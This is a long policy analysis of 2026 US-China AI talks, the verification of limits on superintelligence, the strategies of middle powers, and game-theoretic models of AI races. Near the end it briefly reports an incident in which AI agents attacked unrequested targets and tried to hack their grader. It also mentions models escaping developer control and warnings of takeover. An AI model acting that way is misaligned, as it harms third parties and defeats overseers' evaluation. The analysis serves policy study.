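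The Washington summit, from 23 to 25 September, produced two commitments that both governments put in writing: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the dialogue an "AI Dialogue", while the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

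The American name for the dialogue is misleading because the talks are not specifically about AI far more capable than people. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, but Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

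Neither government has explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. A criminal gang's AI-run cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control might or might not qualify. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which gave the two governments a way to clear up misunderstandings but did not limit weapons. The new channel would help only if the other side answered, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

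Xi wanted more than a hotline. He told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and not guard against each other, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Two days later, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out opening up American work, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

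Trump said the American lead was a year or more, and that some people thought it was two years. Most estimates are much shorter. A long lead makes an agreement less attractive because winning looks likely. It also leaves more room to slow down, but Trump did not draw that conclusion.

On 10 November Bessent described a more practical purpose for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department announced its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

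The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting comes from Trump alone. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but when asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed a definition, BigGo Finance reports. The next day he promised "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. It also does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, although both governments had scheduled one by the end of that month.

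Beijing's silence is only weak evidence that Trump exaggerated, because the Chinese account also left out the trade truce and chip controls. Xi's published words are compatible with some kind of guardrails, but neither government has named anything that an AI lab in either country would have to do differently.

The statement about military decisions comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed on it. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes it. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then speaks only of "major" operations. The difference is large, because an air-defence system that picks its own targets might break the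 first rule but obey the second. In 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed a narrower principle, that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

Even the broad version could mean little in practice if a person is involved only to approve what the AI proposes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. Unless the two countries define which decisions people must make, he thinks, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

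Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A deal between two countries would be consistent with this and might be easier to negotiate than a global one. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi wants shared rules and technical standards for many countries.

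The summits have made talking about AI a normal part of relations between the two governments, which is useful if an AI system causes an accident that looks like an attack, but they have not slowed the race. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, who thinks China's goal was to keep dragging things out and keep talking. Delay would suit a country that is behind and expects to catch up in the meantime, though it also suits the country that is ahead if it can tighten chip controls during the talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

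### What a limit would count

A promise not to build superintelligence would need more behind it than the two presidents' word. Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment from verification. Commitment attaches a penalty to breaking a promise, such as damage to a government's reputation if the promise was public. Verification lets each side see whether the other is keeping its promise. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic penalty could outweigh a threat to a state's survival, so they rely on verification, which would require something inspectors can count.

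Chips are an obvious thing to monitor, because very few factories can make advanced ones, and inspectors could count new chips as they left the production line. The millions of chips already in use are harder to find, especially the smuggled ones.

Large data centres are easier to find because satellites can see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Katzke and Futerman like this method because it reveals nothing a rival could not already learn. But satellites cannot show what the computers are doing. A limit on the number of calculations used to train a model would address the danger more directly, but only someone with access to the computers could check it.

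A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 combines these approaches. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Governments would also have to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not quickly exceed the training limit.

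Better methods would weaken any such limit. If methods kept improving at their past rate, a permitted run could achieve after four years what would have required a run 64 times larger at the start. To offset this, the parties to the treaty would have to halve the limit every eight months, which would gradually restrict universities and small companies too.

The alternative is to restrict research into better methods, as MIRI's draft also would. That is much harder to check, because a researcher can work out a new method on a whiteboard. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms and training one model across many scattered sites would both make control harder. A limit on training also would not stop a laboratory from using thousands of copies of an existing model to do research. Computing limits are therefore best suited to delaying development by a few years, unless negotiators keep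 revising them.

### What inspectors would learn

Inspections can reassure a rival but also endanger the country that allows them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors with too little access cannot show that a country is complying, but if they have too much, they learn things that would help the rival in a war, and the country may prefer to pay for an arms race.

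The conflict between verification and security is severe for AI. A complete list of a country's data centres would help a rival check that none was breaking the agreement, but the rival could also use it to target missiles. An inspector who examined a training run closely enough to identify it might learn the methods that make the leader's models better. Inspections could also expose the follower's secrets. If American inspectors counted the chips in Chinese laboratories, they might find some that had arrived illegally, and Washington could use the evidence to close the remaining smuggling routes.

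These dangers would affect the two sides differently. The leader has more methods worth stealing, so it has more reason to refuse inspections inside its laboratories. The follower may have more reason to hide its weaknesses, because if the leader learned how few good chips the follower had, it might decide it could safely race ahead.

Researchers have looked for ways to check a training run without exposing it. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The owner would later disclose how it trained the model, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen steps and check the results against the saved records. They could do this on computers inside the owner's building, so the model and its training data would never leave.

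Inspectors may need to check only a small random sample of chips. If one registered chip in every 100 were working on a forbidden run, checking 300 at random would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips. They would miss any chips that nobody had registered, so Shavit's proposal also requires tracking chips from the factory.

Both countries would have to trust the equipment. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in a chip the company was selling in China, and Nvidia denied there were any. A government that suspects this is unlikely to let American-designed chips monitor its most important laboratories. Chinese-designed chips would raise the same problem for Washington.

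Katzke and Futerman suggest separating the data centres that train the most advanced models from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other. This would protect many military secrets at little cost, but it would do much less to protect trade secrets. Owners would also lose some flexibility, since they can normally switch the same chips between training and other work. Katzke and Futerman also argue that states would accept some leaks because the treaty would be so valuable. That may be true of a government that greatly fears losing control of AI, but not of one whose president says that a leader in AI should not open up its work.

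The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would reveal far less. It could help each country's laboratories notice dangerous behaviour in their own models, which is useful even between enemies, but it would not show whether either country had a secret project.

### Why missiles were easier than germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how inspections can work. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846.

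American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what left it. The factory had stopped making the SS-20, which the treaty banned, but still made the SS-25, which it allowed, and parts of the two missiles looked very similar. The inspectors measured the containers and X-rayed part of them. This let them tell the missiles apart without seeing the whole design. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at an American factory in Utah.

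The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly under cover of a civilian drug organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

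Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. The same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, so an inspector has to learn a great deal about a plant to be sure of its purpose.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose 2023 study Katzke and Futerman also use, explain the difference between such cases by how easily a technology's military uses can be distinguished from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the economy and the armed forces. The banned missiles were fairly easy to distinguish and no civilian industry used them, while biotechnology is the opposite. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is like biotechnology but think superintelligence would be more like the missiles.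 They expect a project to build it to stand out because of its size, and they point out that no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it does not exist.

AI data centres are large, but the work inside them looks much more like biotechnology than a separate military project. American companies are trying to reach superintelligence by improving the general-purpose models they sell, using the same chips and many of the same employees. Their customers and investors depend on that work continuing. An agreement would therefore have to restrict a large commercial industry, and companies would have strong reasons to oppose it.

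The two cases also differ in how much a cheat could gain. If the Soviet Union had hidden a few dozen SS-20s, the United States could still have deterred it with thousands of nuclear weapons, so inspectors did not have to catch every violation. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile, but the violation had not threatened America's ability to retaliate. If advocates of racing are right about what superintelligence could do, a country that built it in secret might leave its rival with no way to deter it.

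### When someone cheats

Katzke and Futerman expect little cheating, because they see the race as a trust dilemma. They think the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce the agreement. They contrast this with AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 argument in TIME that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Their argument works only if each side believes that the other prefers mutual restraint to winning alone. At the news conference where he promised joint guardrails, Trump made that harder for Beijing to believe by also saying, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times.

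The damage from cheating depends on how close superintelligence is. Suppose both countries stop, but one secretly continues at a tenth of its former speed. After a year it has gained about five weeks of normal progress. If the other country then discovers this and has kept its data centres in working order, it can catch up in about five weeks. That lead matters little if superintelligence is still five years of work away, but if it is only a month away, the cheat gets there in about ten months, before the other country finds out.

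Both sides would also need to agree in advance on a response to violations that stops short of war. Under the missile treaty, the United States could do little except complain for years and then withdraw. Withdrawal is a poor response to a hidden AI project, because it restarts the race with the cheater ahead. Faster inspections of suspicious sites would help. So would an automatic halt to chip sales, although China would have less to lose if it already made its own chips.

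Agreeing on limits early would be safest, while a country that cheated would still have a long way to go and inspectors could make mistakes and still catch it in time. But that is also when the danger of losing control seems most speculative, and when a country confident in its lead sees the least reason to give it up. If Washington waits until the danger is obvious, both countries may be so close to superintelligence that even a small hidden project would be enough to win the race.

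## What countries and companies outside the lead do

Most governments have no chance of building superintelligence first. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls countries "middle powers" if they cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still want to influence how others develop and govern it. If being first brings a decisive advantage, someone else will hold it over them. They should therefore lose less than either leader would from a limit on everyone, because they don't expect to win the race. Yet most of them have spent 2025 and 2026 trying to get closer to a leader.

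### Bargaining for access

Chatham House describes aligned states as committing fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The United Arab Emirates made such a bargain in May 2025, when it agreed to host Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would run. In return, it promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own and to bring its security rules closer to those of the United States. G42 had already cut its ties with Huawei under American pressure.

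A year later, guaranteed access looked doubtful. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts how Anthropic extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the order, but allies had learned that it could withdraw in a day the access they had bargained for.

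On 15 November nine countries joined the United States in a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, all members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

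### Building at home, or borrowing

The European Union has gone furthest in building its own computing capacity. By November 2026 it had set up 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to computing power, and it was preparing seven larger ones. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, expected these projects to receive about €30 billion but said that technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). The €30 billion is about a twentieth of what American companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. Finland and Estonia nonetheless wrote to other members that Europe "can still compete" at the frontier, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. They wanted Europe to have its own models partly so that it could influence models built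 elsewhere.

Adapting another developer's model costs much less than training one from scratch. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its model for South-East Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen, after basing earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Nobody can switch off weights that a country has already downloaded, which is an advantage over the access Washington suspended in June. The country still needs chips to run them, and it has to wait for someone else to release the next version.

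Russia has also turned to Chinese AI, partly because sanctions make the best chips hard to get. In an order published on 1 January 2025, Vladimir Putin told his government and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank and one of Russia's main AI developers, to work more closely with China on AI. That July another Russian bank, T-Bank, released a model built on China's Qwen. Russia differs from the middle powers because it has thousands of nuclear weapons and capable hackers. It cannot expect to win the race, but it could sabotage a project or threaten war, and like China it has reason to fear an AI that could defeat its arsenal. An agreement between Washington and Beijing that ignored Moscow would leave this danger in place. Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November, but the columnist Gideon Rachman judged that they had agreed nothing of significance (*The trouble with the middle powers project*,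 The Straits Times, 2026).

### Using a bottleneck

A few countries make things that both leaders need, such as Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that this kind of leverage is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable if AI advances quickly and cheap alternatives fall far behind. In that case, the United States would have the means and the motive to keep the best systems to itself. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, also recommends building strategy around bottlenecks in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*.

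In September 2025, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip sales to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and was pressing the office to leave the capital. Taiwan suspended the restrictions two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. No supplier has yet used chips in this way against the United States. The nearest recent case is Dutch opposition to a new American measure, supported by Anthropic, to curb China's access to chips, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

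The threat would be serious because a year without new chips could set American laboratories back six or seven months, about as long as their average lead over China. That estimate uses the Institute for Progress's conversion and assumes the laboratories would normally double their computing power twice in a year. But few of the suppliers want China to catch up. Washington could also retaliate, since Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection and ASML makes the light sources for its best machines at a site in San Diego.

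### The case for acting together

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, argues that a race would leave middle powers worse off however it ended. Miotti heads ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. If automated research keeps widening the leader's advantage and no international limits stop the race, the model leads to one of three outcomes:

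- One superpower achieves permanent dominance.
- A superpower that is losing attacks first, which starts a major war.
- People lose control of the AI, with human extinction as a possible result.

A middle power has little say over which of these happens. If it supports one superpower and hopes for the best, it makes what Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, its patron must win, keep control of its AI, avoid a great war, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing compels it to. Even with fairly favorable odds of 60%, 85%, 90% and 70% for these four conditions, the wager succeeds only about 32% of the time.

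That is a good argument against the race but a weaker one against wagering on a patron, because a neutral country would face the same war and loss of control without an ally among the possible winners. For a country that cannot stop the race, choosing a patron could still be the best option. The model also assumes that superintelligence will be decisive. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, Britain, France and India would keep their independence whoever built superintelligence first, and the countries they protect might too.

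*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition whose members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and stop importing AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous research, the penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to sanctions and then to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. Members would all act at the same time so that a superpower could not easily single one out for punishment. If enough countries joined, each superpower could isolate the other by joining too, and might then prefer cooperation to racing.

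The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The nearest thing to such a coalition is the group that signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway led in September. The signatories were the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, and von der Leyen. Those countries have roughly 15% of the world's GDP but only about 6% of its population. Adding India would bring them to about 19% of GDP and 24% of population, and adding France as well would bring them above 20% of GDP. Without India, they would need several other very populous countries. India has instead signed the American declaration on supply chains.

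The call also includes compulsory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and study of an international body that could verify standards and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. This is much less than an embargo, with no cap on capability or penalty for refusing. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up in October, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, and left experts to examine possible international mechanisms.

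Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers exert stronger pressure by admitting AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies pass agreed safety tests and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their commentary. Companies would be reluctant to give up customers in Europe, India and Japan, but the rule would cover only the models they sold there. A laboratory could still win the race by using its best model privately to automate research, without ever selling it.

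### Why most have chosen access

Each country benefits from access immediately and individually. Suppose a working limit is worth 100 to each of 25 middle powers, and each would lose 5 in access and trade by defying Washington. If every member raises the chance of success by four percentage points, all 25 together would secure the limit, and each would come out 95 ahead. But a country deciding alone sees an expected gain of 4 and a loss of 5, so it stays out. The coalition's activation rule is a sensible response, because countries could sign without losing much until enough others had signed. They would still have to carry out the embargo afterwards, when each would prefer that the others take the losses.

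Many governments also don't expect superintelligence soon. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate how fast AI is advancing and so mishandle their position. A government that expects useful software and some cyberattacks will want the best software and a way to report the attacks.

The rivalry gives middle powers some bargaining strength too. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, advises them to exploit America's need for their help against China. They would support the United States but keep China as a fallback, threaten to send chip-making equipment elsewhere, and ask for kill switches in American AI systems. Their aim would be a superintelligence that refused to crush them. This might work, but only while the race is close. A settlement between the superpowers would remove most of the leverage.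 A country following this advice therefore has some reason not to demand the limits that Amadori and colleagues want it to demand.

Most middle powers pursue more than one option. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both the September call and the American declaration. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes Singapore, South Korea and India as combining delay, selective alignment and mediation between rival systems. This keeps their options open but does little to slow either leader. Their leverage is greatest early on. Amadori and colleagues expect superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years, and concede that complete isolation may not deter a country that thinks it is close to superintelligence.

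### How trailing companies compete

A company that trails the leader has less to lose by giving its model away. It could not have charged much for the model anyway, because customers who need the best one will buy the leader's. It may even gain if it earns money in another way. Alibaba and Nvidia both publish open models, and Alibaba rents out computing power while Nvidia sells the chips to run them.

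A company outside the lead can also cut prices. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Suppose a cheap model completes a task 70% of the time and a model that costs 30 times as much completes it 95% of the time. If a computer can check the result and the attempts are independent, at least one of three tries with the cheap model will succeed about 97% of the time, for a tenth of what one try with the expensive model costs. Programming often comes close to these conditions. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and advertised it as comparable to the top American models at a fraction of the cost, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026).

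Chinese developers may share their models less freely if they become more successful. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

Companies can also try to restrain the leader through governments. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and incorporated his AI company, xAI, the same month. Musk had warned about AI for years, so the letter was not simply a tactic, but the pause would have kept OpenAI from training more powerful models while xAI caught up. In December 2024 Meta asked California's attorney general to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

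Trailing companies have much less to gain from rules that also bind them. Mistral, the leading French developer, joined other European companies in July 2025 in asking the EU to delay parts of its AI law. Mistral did later sign a call for independent testing that President Macron organised in November 2026, but so did OpenAI and Anthropic. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

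### American companies on Chinese models

Some American companies use Chinese open models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month inquiry into why these companies do so. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the chairmen that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The chairmen concluded that the United States had no open model competitive in both price and performance.

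In August, 60% of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. The figure misses companies that run models on their own computers. It probably also overstates open models' share of overall use, since people who use such a service are looking for a good price. Airbnb said that the AI it used was overwhelmingly American, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

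The chairmen call the spread of open models a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence. They compare it to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They have some evidence of intent, since researchers at a Chinese state academy described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But the comparison exaggerates how hard the models are to replace. The chairmen themselves write that replacing a model can take months, whereas removing the telecoms equipment took years. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the chairmen it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". The greater danger is that American open-model developers may never earn enough to catch up.

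The 12 recommendations from US lawmakers include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Kyle Chan thinks a general ban could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, which would make it harder to impose. Another proposal is a national programme that would give American open-model developers public computing power and lawful access to the leading American models for training. Uren supports the plan but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it. The programme would let American developers legally distil the leading models, but Chinese companies could then download whatever those developers published.

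### What the leader has to manage

Each partner with access to the leader's secrets adds to the risk of a leak. If 15 foreign data centres each held a copy of a model's weights and each had an independent 3% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 37%. The leader can reduce this risk by keeping the weights at home, and can reduce distillation by cutting off foreign users, but either step makes siding with it less attractive.

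A treaty between the United States and China to limit AI development would do little about a large data centre in the Gulf or a European project unless those governments accepted it too. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could help enforce it by refusing to supply chips or chipmaking equipment to a country that broke it, and they would be more willing to do so if they had helped to write it.

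The United States needs help from many of the same countries to compete. Its export controls on China work only if the Dutch keep restricting ASML and if Malaysia and Singapore keep checking where chips go. With each new rule, Washington asks them to give up business to support the American lead, but it has already shown that it can withhold the benefits of that lead from them. After the cut-off in June, even a loyal ally has good reason to keep a Chinese open model as a backup.

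## How pressure from behind cuts into safety

A follower that is close enough to win gives the leader a reason to skip whatever slows it down, including tests and other precautions, even if the follower never steals or sabotages anything. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a racing winner avoids disaster 85% of the time, however close its rival is. In other models, competitors choose how careful to be, and the size of the lead then matters a great deal.

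### How a lead turns into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

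A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how bad the team thinks losing is. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Its payoff from winning would then be just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. It will therefore undercut the leader when

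s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

A leader that chose a safety level above Δ/e would lose the race. It has no reason to go below Δ/e either, because its own payoff is s. So it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and justify it in one line. The formula describes where the teams stop if they start with full precautions and gradually cut them in response to each other. When e is below 1, lower levels of precaution can also be stable if the follower has already cut further, so the formula gives the safest of the possible results.

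With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. At that level, the follower gains nothing by cutting its own safety to win. Winning would give it a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.6, which is also an expected payoff of 0.3.

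The enmity in this derivation is the follower's, so how much the leader hates losing doesn't affect its safety level. When an American politician calls the race existential, perhaps to impress voters, the harm in this model comes from convincing Beijing that losing would be unbearable. Raising China's enmity from 0.4 to 1 would cut American safety from 0.5 to 0.2. Theft by spies shrinks the lead, which is the other term in the formula. Halving the lead halves the leader's safety, unless the original lead was more than enough for full precautions.

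More teams usually make things worse, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, independently of the others, the average gap between the top two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

The model overstates how much safety teams give up in close races. It predicts that two equally able teams would take no precautions at all, even if they disliked each other only slightly, and no real AI company behaves like that. One reason is that the team with the higher score always wins in the model, however small the difference. Another is that precautions only slow a team down, whereas a real company with an unreliable product loses customers. The formula is more reliable for predicting whether a closer or more frightened rival makes the leader more or less careful than for estimating the chance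 of disaster.

### Whether rivals should know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams can take more risks when they know more. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and their capabilities vary over a range one and a half times as wide as the head start a team would gain by dropping all precautions. Their formulas put the chance of disaster at 25% if nobody knows any team's capability, 50% if each team knows only its own, and 52% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows its rival is just behind has more reason to cut a precaution, because it can see that a small cut will decide the race, while the same cut would only slightly improve the odds of a team that doesn't know where it stands.

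Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think this result depends on two extreme assumptions, that the better team always wins and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Their model adds luck to the race and lets the loser's AI cause a disaster too.

In one model of the race, revealing capabilities leads competitors to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to take fewer precautions if they discover they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead in performance nearly guarantees coming first. When luck matters more, the race is often safer if all competitors know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. The race becomes riskier if the loser's AI is also dangerous, partly because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions, and partly because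 each side can rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its own.

This is more realistic, since nobody can predict exactly which research method will work. But the competitors in this model choose their safety level only once, while real companies publish a result, watch how a rival reacts and change course every few weeks.

The effect of openness could reverse as a race nears its end. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while it shows that the rival is years from AGI, because the leader then has time to be careful. Near the end, a follower would learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. The case for sharing information is therefore strongest early in the race.

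### Why an accident might not stop the race

Tan's model of rivals who each fear that the other is about to deploy AGI has two important thresholds. Suppose again that deployment costs 1, that there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each side 20, and that the winner keeps the whole prize. In the formulas, I is the cost of deployment, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, and D is the damage from a catastrophe:

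- Going first is better than letting the rival go first if a safe AGI is worth more than I/π, which is 1.25 here.
- Deployment has a positive expected value only if a safe AGI is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 6.25 here.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". An AGI worth 2 falls inside it, so each side would deploy even though it expected to lose by doing so. Doubling the damage to 40 raises the upper threshold to 11.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss.

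*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), an earlier draft of the same paper, concludes that "warning shots" are unlikely to stop the race. These are accidents that do serious harm but fall short of a global catastrophe, such as an AI cutting power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Such an accident might convince both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But the shared danger would not give either side a reason to let the other go first, and if each trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, both have a reason to hurry.

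The weak point is that developers can learn from an accident not only how bad a catastrophe would be, but also that the technology is less reliable than they believed. In the example, if both sides came to think that an AGI had only a 40% chance of being safe, the lower threshold would rise to 2.5. An AGI worth 2 would then no longer be worth rushing out, because the chance of getting the prize would be too low.

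Small changes to the payoffs could also remove the incentive to deploy first. In the example, it would be enough to guarantee the follower a fifth of the benefits. It would also be enough to make whoever deployed first pay a penalty of slightly more than 3 if the system failed, even though each side loses 20 in the catastrophe. The money would have to be set aside beforehand, since nobody could collect it after a real catastrophe. Tan aims for a much higher penalty, twice the damage, to make the deployer count the harm to both sides, but admits that nobody could post that much.

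In the summer of 2026, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei cites the incident as one of two reasons for wanting a slower pace, and warns that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to make pacing possible.

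Tan's prediction has been more accurate about governments than about companies. Trump and Beijing both dismissed the call for a slower pace, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let independent evaluators inside. The warning has had some effect on how companies work but has not yet slowed the industry.

### How the number of companies matters

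*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines companies that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It assumes that coming first is extremely valuable and that an unsafe AGI might bring "doom" for everyone. If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry puts a larger share into speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

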